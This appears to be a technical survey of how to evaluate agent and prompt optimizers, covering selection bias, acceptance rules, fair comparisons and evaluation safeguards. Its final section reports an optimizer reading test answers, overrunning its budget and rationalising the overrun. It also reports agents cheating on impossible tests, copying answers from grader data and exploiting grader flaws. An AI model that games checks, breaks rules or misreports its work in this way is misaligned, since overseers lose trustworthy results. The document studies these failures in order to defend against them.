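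To measure how much gain selection alone could produce, researchers estimated the original skill's probability of passing each validation task. They then simulated optimizers whose candidates were all copies of the original, using each optimizer's real acceptance rule. For the GEPA and SkillOpt runs on DeepSeek, selecting among these copies produced a gain at least as large as the reported one in 56 to 94% of simulations.

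Much of this false gain came from the starting score, because in all of those runs the optimizer measured progress from the lowest of the original skill's two or three recorded validation scores. When Zhou and colleagues drew the starting score at random instead, copies reached the gains reported for customer service in only 2 to 17% of simulations. A starting score that is low by chance can therefore inflate a gain as much as a final score that is high by chance, which is another reason to run the starting agent again alongside the winner.

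The optimizers found real improvements when the original skill was poor. GEPA and SkillOpt started from the words "Solve the task." and raised GPT-6-Luna's test success on the business tasks by 19.4 and 18.3 points.

### Larger, fresh or protected selection sets

A larger selection set reduces the bias most reliably, but each comparison takes more compute. In the pre-registered study, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where there was little to gain.

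For GEPA, a larger validation set made the reported gains more accurate without increasing the real ones. The budget limited the number of scored answers, so a run with 16 validation items could explore far more programs. After 2,250 scored answers, the runs with 16 items had collected an average of 91 programs, compared with nine for the runs with 256 items. The wider search seems to have made up for the poorer choice among candidates. A team that can run a separate final test may therefore be better off searching on a small set, as long as it ignores the gain measured during the search.

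Drawing a fresh set for every round prevents luck from accumulating, but it also removes the protection of lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one preliminary experiment on TREC with three runs. The loops accepted 33 edits with fresh sets and 16 with a reused set, and the share of harmful edits was 39% compared with 25%. The final real gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with the reused set. The loops with fresh sets also had fewer valid candidates per round, which may explain part of the difference.

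A third approach is to reuse the set but reveal less about it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed this for data analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). With their algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst works freely on training data and submits each result for checking. If the training score is close to the score on the protected set, the analyst learns only that they are close, a single bit of information, and so can hardly adapt to the protected items.

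According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the protected set's size. Agent benchmarks are also very small for this purpose. With 36 validation tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so "close" would have to include differences larger than most of the gains an optimizer is meant to find. Hiding the scores reduces overfitting to the tasks but not this noise.

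### Stricter acceptance rules

A loop could also require more evidence before it replaces the incumbent. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same items, and the test ignores every item on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate for each remaining item, so the wealth grows by half if only the candidate succeeds and halves if only the incumbent does. The loop accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

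If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are at best fair, so by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore check the wealth after every item and stop early without raising the risk of a false acceptance. But accepting a candidate takes at least eight wins, since seven in a row bring the wealth only to 17.

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that edited their own instructions, using 40 items to select edits. When no real improvement was available, greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't help on fresh items. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. Shawn also planted a harmful instruction for the loop to find and remove. PACE accepted only the edit that removed it, but an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items did equally well. When the planted problem was milder,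 PACE gained 14 of the 18 points available, while greedy acceptance gained all 18.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each decision, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang point out that the limit no longer holds if a loop picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses test items from round to round.

How strict a rule should be depends on what the proposed edits are usually like. If their true gains average μ with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent with standard deviation e, then the expected true gain of a candidate with measured gain x is μ + h²(x − μ). This is positive only if

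> x > −μe²/s².

For the smaller model on TREC, rewrites after the first round had μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 points. The loop should accept only measured gains above 5.8 points when e = 5.6 points, as in the 16-item example, and above 0.4 points when e = 1.4 points.

Hu and Tang built a rule on this principle, using preliminary runs to estimate μ and s. For single decisions on 16 fresh items, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points, but it did not help over whole runs. In the pre-registered study with 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and a rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. On TREC, a conventional significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance for the two models.

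One likely reason is that a loop can undo a slightly harmful edit later, but rejecting one of the few large improvements gives up most of the available gain. Greedy acceptance may also already be cautious because of lock-in.

Hu and Tang tried a betting test similar to PACE in preliminary runs with three seeds, but the pre-registered runs did not include PACE. On TREC, the test accepted no edits with 16 items and so gained nothing, while greedy loops gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points from three accepted edits, while greedy loops gained 17.8 points from 13. On Banking77, greedy loops lost 4 to 5 points, while the betting test left the instruction unchanged. Strict rules seem most useful when few edits help, which is often the case for an agent that already works well.

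For agents, requiring a candidate to beat the incumbent twice may be a reasonable compromise. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that accepts any candidate with a higher score in one validation run accepted 24–41% of candidates identical to the incumbent. Requiring the candidate to win a second run as well cut this to 6–17%, and the rule still accepted 55–94% of candidates that truly solved two more tasks. Comparing totals over three runs accepted 34–45% of identical candidates, more than a single run did, because totals tie less often.

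*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of re-testing. Its optimizer provisionally accepts a candidate if the total of its pass rates rises and its losses on individual tasks add up to no more than a set tolerance. The optimizer then runs the candidate again, including on tasks that its ancestors solved, before other candidates can build on it. This should remove many candidates that scored well by luck, although the tolerance has to allow for losses that are due to chance.

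With this system, an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 7.7 points to 83.2%, but the search had used the same 89 tasks. On TerminalWorld, where the search used 94 tasks and the final test used 41 others, the score rose by 7.3 points to 68.3%, a gain of three tasks with one attempt at each. The TerminalWorld result is better evidence of improvement than the Terminal-Bench score, but the comparison is with the original agent, so we can't tell how much the re-testing contributed.

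### Correcting the reported gain

A team can also correct the score it reports without changing the search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate set of items in two. In each split, it uses one half to set each candidate's weight and the other half to score the candidates, so no candidate is scored on the items that set its weight. It then averages the results over the splits.

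SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, with 11 models and two prompt optimizers. The highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it.

However, the reference uses SIREN's own weighting, which gives the best candidate little extra weight. A candidate that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the gap between it and the highest score is the real advantage of deploying the best candidate. The paper also tests a simpler method that picks the best candidate on one half of the items and scores it on the other. The highest score exceeded this method's estimate by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is probably closer to the selection error in these experiments.

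The simplest correction is an *audit set*, a group of items that the loop never uses to choose between candidates. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 such items and took the difference. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items runs on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average, and the audit removed this bias.

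Single audits were still imprecise, with a typical error of 5.7 points when the average real gain was 6.2. Some of that error came from the reference score, which was based on only 300 items. After allowing for the reference's error, an audit would need more than 400 items, nearly five times the number of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, to reduce its own error to 2 points.

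## Comparing optimizers across separate runs

A final audit can establish that one optimizer improved one agent. Papers often go further and claim that optimizer A is better than optimizer B, sometimes with B's results copied from an earlier paper. Such a claim compares two measured gains:

> A's lead = (A's final score − A's starting score) − (B's final score − B's starting score).

Comparing the gains from two optimizers requires four scores, a starting score and a final score for each. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 6 points. If both optimizers start from the same agent and the experimenters measure that agent's score only once, the starting scores cancel and the standard error falls to 4.2 points.

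For the lead to show that A is the better optimizer, the two experiments have to share:

- the starting agent, including the measurement of its score
- the target model
- the tasks and their division into development, validation and test sets
- the grader
- the budget
- the computing conditions
- the number of repetitions and the rule for choosing which run to report

Published comparisons often miss at least one of these, and the effect can be large enough to change the winner.

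### Different baselines

Tsui and colleagues compared their unguided coding agents with SkillOpt using the scores in SkillOpt's paper, without running it again. The score that paper gives for the agent before optimization differs from the starting score Tsui and colleagues measured, although both target agents use GPT-5.4 mini. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores. The lead in gain is calculated after subtracting each study's own starting score.

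| Benchmark | Unoptimized agent, Tsui and colleagues | Unoptimized agent, SkillOpt's paper | Coding agents' lead in final score | Coding agents' lead in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 0.277 | 0.361 | +0.219 | +0.303 |
| OfficeQA | 0.322 | 0.221 | +0.051 | −0.050 |
| ALFWorld | 0.578 | 0.731 | +0.140 | +0.293 |
| SearchQA | 0.764 | 0.759 | +0.022 | +0.017 |
| LiveMath | 0.261 | 0.147 | +0.321 | +0.207 |

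On ALFWorld, the coding agents gained 0.420 over their own baseline but would have gained only 0.267 over the published one. On SpreadsheetBench, the two figures are 0.417 and 0.333. On OfficeQA and LiveMath, the gain over their own baseline is the smaller figure, so the coding agents' average lead over SkillOpt is about 0.15 whether measured by gain or by final score. But on OfficeQA, the coding agents have the higher final score while SkillOpt has the larger gain.

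Which method is right depends on why the baselines differ. If one study's grader or data lowered every agent's score, subtracting the baselines corrects for this. If the starting agents themselves differed and the optimizer could rewrite them completely, the final scores are the better comparison. ALFWorld is probably closer to the second case, because most of the coding agents' final versions were fixed programs that kept little of the starting agent. No published result shows which case applies to OfficeQA, and finding out would require running both optimizers from the same agent.

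The same starting agent can have two baselines. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. Five of its 25 tasks supply a working agent, the *starter*, and ask for a higher benchmark score. The paper reports normalized gain, the percentage of the remaining gap that each optimizer closed. Of 25 runs, 13 scored above the starter, nine scored below it and three matched it. A sign test on the individual runs found only five clear differences, three of them gains.

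One of the five benchmarks is τ³, a set of customer-service tasks with 40 held for the final test. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 4.3% of the gap there, which fits a net gain of one task over a starter that failed 23. DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed 15.8%, which fits a net gain of three tasks over a starter that failed 19. If each task counts as passed or failed, no single starting score fits both values, so the same starter probably scored 42.5% in GPT-5.6 Sol's session and 52.5% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. GPT-5.6 Sol's candidate would then have passed 18 tasks, one more than the starter in its own session but three fewer than the starter in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

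The strength of the starting agent can also reverse a ranking. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues started the same optimizers from several GAIA agents. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a normalized gain of 0.38 over its three coding harnesses when it started from a stub that answers no questions, compared with 0.29 for Kimi K3. When they started from OpenCode, a working agent, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.08 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.23. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors. Building an agent from nothing and improving a decent one seem to be partly separate skills.

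### Different tasks and graders

Comparing optimizers on their development tasks can show a large lead that disappears on held-out tasks. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash both tried to improve an agent for PinchBench by using keywords to match each task to instructions written for the kinds of task in the development set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agent gained 59.4 points on the development tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gained 8.1, but on the held-out tasks both agents scored about 15 points below their starter agent.

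A grader can favour one side without anyone intending it. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the three models building agents, and it was also the judge and the model inside every finished agent. On three tasks that require a new agent from scratch, it averaged 33.5 points out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may be better at building agents, but it may also write prompts that work better with itself inside the agent, or give higher scores to its own style. Separating these explanations would require a second judge and a second model inside the agents.

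Computing conditions matter for the same reason, since a time limit alone can move one model's score by ten points and hardly affect another's.

### What the budget counts

In *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues gave every optimizer the same number of evaluations. Tsui and colleagues instead set a dollar limit, which also covered the optimizer's own model calls. Those calls took about two thirds of the money. A limit on evaluations would have left out nearly all the spending by unguided optimizers on ALFWorld, where they had a $10 budget and spent an average of $9.11 on their own calls and $0.64 on running the target agent.

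Whether a budget is set in evaluations or dollars affects which optimizers do well. An optimizer with an expensive model can reason at length before each edit without using up a budget of evaluations, but under a dollar budget that reasoning leaves less money for evaluations. A team that pays for both reasoning and evaluations should probably count both, while a team whose tests take hours might care only about the number of evaluations.

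Some limits also have little effect. *HarnessOpt-Bench* allows 200 evaluation calls and separately limits how many task attempts those calls may include. The median optimizer made eight calls but used 83% of its task attempts, and 101 of the 180 runs used up the attempts on at least one set of tasks. Doubling the call limit would therefore have changed little.

The benchmark puts no limit on the optimizer's own inference, so the winners might have won by using more of it. Ursekar and colleagues checked this by comparing repeated runs of the same model and coding harness on the same task. Doubling the output tokens was associated with a change of −0.005 in normalized gain (95% interval −0.055 to +0.029), so extra tokens within one configuration apparently made little difference. The check removes all differences between models before fitting the slope, so token use could still explain some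 of those differences.

The finished agents also differ in how many tokens they use. On OfficeQA, agents built by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a normalized gain of 0.60 and used an average of 2.57 million tokens per attempt. Agents built by Claude Sonnet 5 in mini-swe-agent, a coding harness that all the models used, had a gain of 0.54 and used 0.60 million. The Opus-built agents therefore used more than four times as many tokens for about four more percentage points of accuracy, although their token use varied widely between runs.

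Skills with similar success rates can differ in token use. The sixteen skills that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded about as often as the original skill, but agents using them read about 16% more input tokens. Half of the rules the optimizers added were instructions for the agent to check its work. Each check takes extra turns, and this agent harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn.

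### Improving the agent or running it more often

An optimizer uses many runs of the target agent, and those runs could have gone into extra attempts at the tasks instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with the same starting agent harness and five runs per task:

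- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts at each task.
- *Sequential refinement* makes five attempts in a row, and the agent reads a summary of the previous attempt before the next.
- *Harness evolution* runs an optimizer, here Agentic Harness Engineering, for five rounds to produce one agent harness for all tasks.
- *Harness scaling* rewrites the agent harness separately for each task after each attempt.

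In one experiment, the methods never saw test results. With parallel sampling, the model chose among its own five attempts. In the other, every method learned which attempts had passed. The table shows percentages averaged over the three models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, pass@1 | With test results, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
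| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains from harness evolution come largely from making several attempts. On a single attempt, where a better agent should score higher, the optimized agent scored only 2.1 points above the starting agent. When success on any of five attempts counted, the optimized agent scored 79.0% and the starting agent scored 82.0%.

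The comparison of 82.0% with 69.7% is unfair to the optimizer, though. Parallel sampling has the same score in both columns because it uses the tests to select a successful attempt whenever there is one. The evolved agent gets one attempt and no such help. When both get five attempts, parallel sampling leads by 3 points, and without test results it leads by 5.

Those leads are also fairly uncertain, because each result averages only two runs. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same starting agent scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other. The evolved agent scored 57.4% with that model, which is half a point above the second score but 2 points below the first. The data don't establish that repetition is better than evolution on these tasks, but they show no sign that evolution is better.

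An optimizer's search costs money once, while parallel sampling costs money on every new task. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 runs. For N new tasks, the evolved agent needs 445 + N runs in total and parallel sampling with five attempts per task needs 5N, so the evolved agent needs fewer runs after about 111 new tasks, ignoring the optimizer's own inference. This advantage depends on the improvement carrying over to new tasks, and on Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues found limited generalization to tasks outside the search.

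The experiment also tested evolution under difficult conditions. The starting agent already solved two thirds of the tasks, and the optimizer had five rounds, half as many as in Lin and colleagues' own campaign. The team disabled the optimizer's search for outside information to keep it from retrieving solutions built for the benchmark. Another optimizer or a longer search might do better.

On long-horizon games, rewriting the agent was a better use of the budget than sequential refinement. Scores were 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and 11% higher on the games in EdgeBench, another benchmark. Wang and colleagues say games suit this approach because they are hard enough to leave room for improvement, their rules force the agent to adapt, and they provide detailed feedback during play.

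The 80% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 5 points to 9 or from 40 to 72. The optimizer also adapted the agent to each game separately. The result therefore supports rewriting an agent to solve one difficult problem, which is a different aim from producing an agent that will do well on new problems.

The two findings are compatible. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that fails once often succeeds on another try, so retrying is hard to improve on. An agent that has misunderstood a game's rules will probably repeat the mistake on every attempt, so changing its method helps more than retrying.

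### How many runs a ranking needs

*HarnessOpt-Bench* has one of the more careful rankings of optimizers. Ursekar and colleagues ranked five models by average gain on each of four tasks in each of two shared coding harnesses, then averaged each model's eight ranks. To measure the uncertainty, they randomly drew three runs from each configuration's original three, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranks. They did this 50,000 times and counted two models as separated if the middle 95% of their rank differences excluded zero.

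| Optimizer model | Overall average rank | In mini-swe-agent | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.12 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.12 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.88 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

The data were enough to separate seven of the ten pairs of models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked last, but the data were not enough to order the three in between. Second place depended on the coding harness, going to Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode and to Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent.

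The top and bottom places look secure, since Claude Opus 5 came first in seven of the eight rankings and GPT-5.6 Terra came last in seven. But the intervals are somewhat too narrow, because resampling only three runs gives a standard error about 18% smaller than the usual formula does. The method also keeps the four benchmarks fixed, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold on other benchmarks.

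Ranking the middle three optimizers would take many more runs. Over the eight combinations of task and shared coding harness, Kimi K3's average normalized gain was 0.33, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.29. The standard error for three runs is typically about 0.05, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.09. By a rough calculation, detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each combination instead of three. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are so close that their order would hardly matter.

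An optimizer's score can vary widely from one run to the next. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add the same features to a tutoring agent in three separate runs under fixed conditions, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. Their main comparison has only one run for each model and task, so a difference between two models on a single task is weak evidence that one is better.

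Scoring one finished agent ten times gives a more accurate score for that agent, but only new optimization runs can show whether the optimizer would produce an equally good one again. *VeRO* uses three optimization runs per configuration, and Ursekar and colleagues recommend adding repeated evaluations of each candidate. *HarnessOpt-Bench* uses both, with three optimization runs and three scorings of every final candidate.

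### The harness as a hidden variable

An optimizer is a model inside a coding harness, and results often change when the model moves to another harness. On BrowseComp-Plus, all five models in *HarnessOpt-Bench* gained more in mini-swe-agent than in their developers' own coding harnesses. GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest optimizer overall, gained 0.37 in mini-swe-agent, much more than GPT-5.6 Sol gained in Codex (0.11) or Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code (0.17). Comparing only these three results would put the models in the wrong order.

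A developer's own coding harness was not consistently better or worse across all four tasks. It won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-swe-agent. Ursekar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models in shared coding harnesses. That is sensible for ranking models, but a buyer who will use Claude Code or Codex needs results for the model in that harness.

In *AgentSWE*, the ranking of two DeepSeek models on the τ³ tasks reversed when the harness changed. In Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed 15.8% of the gap to a perfect score, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the agent worse, at −50.0%. In DeepSeek's own coding harness, V4-Pro scored −28.6% and V4-Flash scored 4.8%. These are single runs on 40 tasks, and the starting score seems to have varied, so chance may explain some of the reversal.

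The code around the target model matters as much. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing agent harnesses on each benchmark without optimizing them. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.8% in OpenHands and 17.2% in mini-swe-agent. An optimizer that starts from mini-swe-agent could therefore gain more than 30 points just by reproducing OpenHands, while one that starts from OpenHands has no such easy gain.

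### Do the gains survive a change of model?

An optimizer that scores higher might have found edits that help agents in general, or edits that suit only one target model. Ursekar and colleagues tested this by running all 180 final candidates from *HarnessOpt-Bench* with two target models that the optimizers had never used. The table shows normalized gains, averaged from the published results over the 15 combinations of optimizer model and coding harness. Each gain is relative to the starting agent running on the same target model.

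| Task | Target model used in the search | GPT-5.4 mini | Second new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.24 (Grok Build 0.1) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 (Grok Build 0.1) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 (gpt-oss-120b) |

Half of the OfficeQA gain carried over to Grok Build 0.1, but most of the other gains nearly disappeared. One reason is that an edit can fix a problem that other models don't have. In one OfficeQA run, an edit made the agent recover tool calls that the DeepSeek target model had written in the middle of its text, which helps only models that also misplace tool calls this way.

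GAIA is a special case because its starting stub fails with every model, so any working agent counts as a gain. A small incompatibility can also look like a total failure to transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol's GAIA agents gained between 0.46 and 0.51 with GPT-5.6 Luna, but all scored zero with Grok Build 0.1 because that model's interface rejected their requests. An engineer could probably fix this quickly, for example by removing an unsupported setting.

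The ranking of optimizers changed less than their gains did. When Ursekar and colleagues averaged the gains over all three target models, the seven pairs of optimizers that had already separated kept the same winners, and an eighth pair separated. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the original target model contributes a third of the average.

The earlier test in *VeRO* had equally mixed results. Ursekar and colleagues took the best agents that two optimizers had built for GPT-4.1 mini and replaced the target model. On TAU-Bench Retail, the agent built by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 24 points with GPT-4.1 and 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target. Its gain with GPT-4.1 mini was 34 points, which is probably too high because it was the best of three optimization runs. On SimpleQA, a gain of 11 points fell to 2 with GPT-4.1 and to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GAIA,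 the optimized agent gained 5 to 8 points with three new models and lost 6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The paper concludes that gains persist within a model family, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4.1 was the only other member of the family tested, and the largest gain carried over almost as well to a Claude model.

A transfer test also requires a real gain in the original setting. Zhou and colleagues moved learned skills to another model or benchmark in nine tests, and only one skill beat the original, by 1.9 points. But most of these skills had not beaten the original on the model and benchmark where the optimizers developed them, so there was little gain to transfer. The extra token use did transfer, with customer-service skills learned on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash using 8 to 38% more input tokens than the original skill when run on GPT-6-Luna.

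### Testing an optimizer's judgment directly

All of these comparisons evaluate an optimizer by the agent it produces, which takes many runs and reveals little about whether the optimizer could predict the effects of its changes. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the optimizer to edit or run anything. The optimizer reads an agent's code, traces and past scores, then ranks four components (prompt, tools, memory and workflow) by how much changing each would help or harm the agent.

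The researchers determined the correct rankings by having several coding agents each write four new versions of a target agent, one for each component. They ran every version and ranked the components by the average change in success rate, then kept 182 scenarios in which the coding agents' rankings agreed reasonably well. An optimizer's performance on this test correlated at 0.602 with how much it improved agents in full optimization runs. The test was at least 8 times cheaper than those runs and 17 times faster.

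The same study gives a reason to look at individual decisions. In 150 agent versions from real optimization runs, reviewers judged 45 to 48% of the optimizers' steps to be harmful. Of the harmful changes outside the prompt, 94.4% were still in the final agent. The reviewers relied on knowledge of the task instead of a measured drop in the score, so the share of harmful steps is partly a matter of judgment. The researchers also showed three optimizers two consecutive versions of an agent and asked whether the update would raise or lower its success rate. Their average accuracies were 55%, 50% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

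Priority ranking avoids some of the problems with separate runs, because every optimizer is given the same agents, evidence and answer key. But it leaves out much of the job, since an optimizer may correctly identify that the tools need work and still write bad ones. The answer key is also noisy, because neighbouring components needed to differ by only half a percentage point in success rate, and many agents vary by more than that between identical runs. Keeping only scenarios with agreement removes some rankings that arose by chance, but probably also removes the hardest decisions. A correlation of 0.602 is high enough for the test to help screen out weak optimizers, but comparing two optimizers with similar results would still require matched runs.

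## Safeguards against gaming and leaked test data

Matched runs compare two optimizers fairly only if both follow the same rules. The easiest way to set a rule is to write it in the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues tested how well that works by running an optimizer without VeRO's usual restrictions. They had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, optimize an agent that answers GPQA's science questions. Claude Code had 98 training questions, 100 test questions and unrestricted command-line access. They told it not to look at the test data or modify the scoring code, and to run no more than eight evaluations on the training set.

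The optimizer broke two of these rules. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, it checked the structure of the dataset and printed a complete test question with its answer. It later printed more test questions. It also evaluated five versions of the agent on the training set and then five more, one of which it had already evaluated. It counted nine in total and described this as "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared".

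Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 258 of the optimizer's messages, and it flagged ten violations. That count exaggerates the problem because six of the flags are for messages that mention the same overrun, and two more are for the command that printed the first test question and for its output.

The instructions were also contradictory. They granted eight evaluations on a validation set that did not exist. They restricted evaluations to the training and validation sets, but told the optimizer to start and finish with an evaluation on the test set. The optimizer apparently applied the unused validation budget to the test set. After one version scored 62% there, it decided to see whether another would do better. Choosing between versions by their test scores biases the final score upward, so this probably matters more than the printed questions. GPT-5.4 did not count it as a violation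 because its own instructions permitted evaluations on any set.

There is no evidence that the leak raised the score. GPT-5.4 also had instructions to look for stored answers in the agent's code and reported finding none. This was a single run, with no matching restricted run for comparison. It is good evidence that a capable model can break a clear rule it has read, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it distorts scores.

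### Why a written rule is not enough

The case for enforcing rules in the environment, meaning the software and permissions around the optimizer, has four premises:

1. Optimizers sometimes break rules they have read.
2. Reviewers cannot reliably find the violations afterwards.
3. The loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so even rare violations can decide the result.
4. The environment can block many violations without hurting honest work.

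How often agents break rules depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the task, so a prompt that works in one setting may do little in another. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested several prompts on coding problems whose tests no correct program can pass. Compared with looser instructions, strict instructions to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on repairs to real software. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut that raises the public score but fails on new data. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the share of runs that took them from 60% to 54%.

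Violations can also be hard to find. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review transcripts of known cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on short problems, but only 42 to 65% on software repairs. According to *EvoSkill v2* (2026), an optimizer that reads the test tasks, or removes the ones it fails, produces a run that looks like a normal success.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate amplifies a low rate of cheating. Suppose a loop tries 20 candidates, each has an independent 5% chance of cheating, and any cheat outscores all honest work. The loop then selects a cheat 64% of the time. If a better prompt cuts each candidate's chance of cheating to 1%, the loop still selects a cheat 18% of the time.

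There is good evidence that changes to the environment reduce gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one task, which required searching a large log file for certain entries, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two commands. Once Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task as intended. Across the experiment, similar hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. However, these agents were doing single tasks, and an optimizer has more time to look for other exploits.

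The argument covers only rules that permissions can express. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the agents could not modify the evaluator, but the shortcuts were in the data. On one task, records from the same source, such as a single user, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's past values instead of predicting new ones. Language-model judges classified 82.5% of the runs on that task as cheating.

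A prompt is still useful in such cases, and so is letting agents stop and ask for human help. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software repairs fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### What VeRO and HarnessOpt-Bench enforce

VeRO puts a program between the optimizer and everything that affects the score. The program rejects evaluations beyond the budget, shows the optimizer only the permitted tasks, and blocks edits to the grader's files.

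Ursekar and colleagues' *HarnessOpt-Bench* keeps the test tasks, the model provider credentials and the program that enforces the budget off the optimizer's machine. Each attempt by the target agent runs in its own temporary, isolated sandbox with few permissions. All model calls pass through a gateway that allows only approved models and counts tokens. This separation is safer than a list of forbidden files because nobody has to anticipate every path to the data.

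| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Saved version of every candidate | Losing track of which code earned a score | A cheat in code that nobody reads |
| Hidden test tasks | Reading test answers or choosing candidates by test score | Answers the model memorized from public data |
| Metered evaluations | Trying more candidates than the budget allows | Lucky winners within the budget |
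| Protected grader files | Rewriting the tests or the score | Output that exploits a flaw in the grader |
| Isolated runs | Copying answers left over from earlier runs | Outside services that change between runs |
| Fixed target model | Swapping in a stronger model | Edits that suit only that model |

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, also recommends that an edited agent never have wider access to files or the network than the version it came from. Otherwise an optimizer could write an agent that reads protected files for it.

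Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that VeRO does not guard against memorization, and that an optimizer could write answers from public copies of a benchmark into the agent. Memorized answers are also a concern in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, which reuses four existing public benchmarks. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses scripts to scan the optimizer's starting files before a run for identifiers of held-out data, tuned settings and unusually precise numbers from answer keys. The scan catches leaks in those files but cannot detect what the model has memorized.

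Even if nobody can edit a grader, ordinary output may still exploit a flaw in it. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2, an optimizer that writes skills for agents, found such a flaw in a spreadsheet benchmark. The grader read the value stored beside each formula without recalculating it, and the optimizer wrote a skill instructing the agent to repair the formula's text and never recalculate. Hidden test tasks would not have exposed the flaw, because it affected every task. The grader in *EvoSkill v2* now recalculates every formula, and the user has to supply the grader.

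Safeguards also have to protect the definition of the task. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system written in the proof language Lean, in which agents can work on the system's own code. An agent with too much access could get its code accepted by weakening the theorem it has to prove or by adding an assumption, so someone other than the optimizer has to control the specification.

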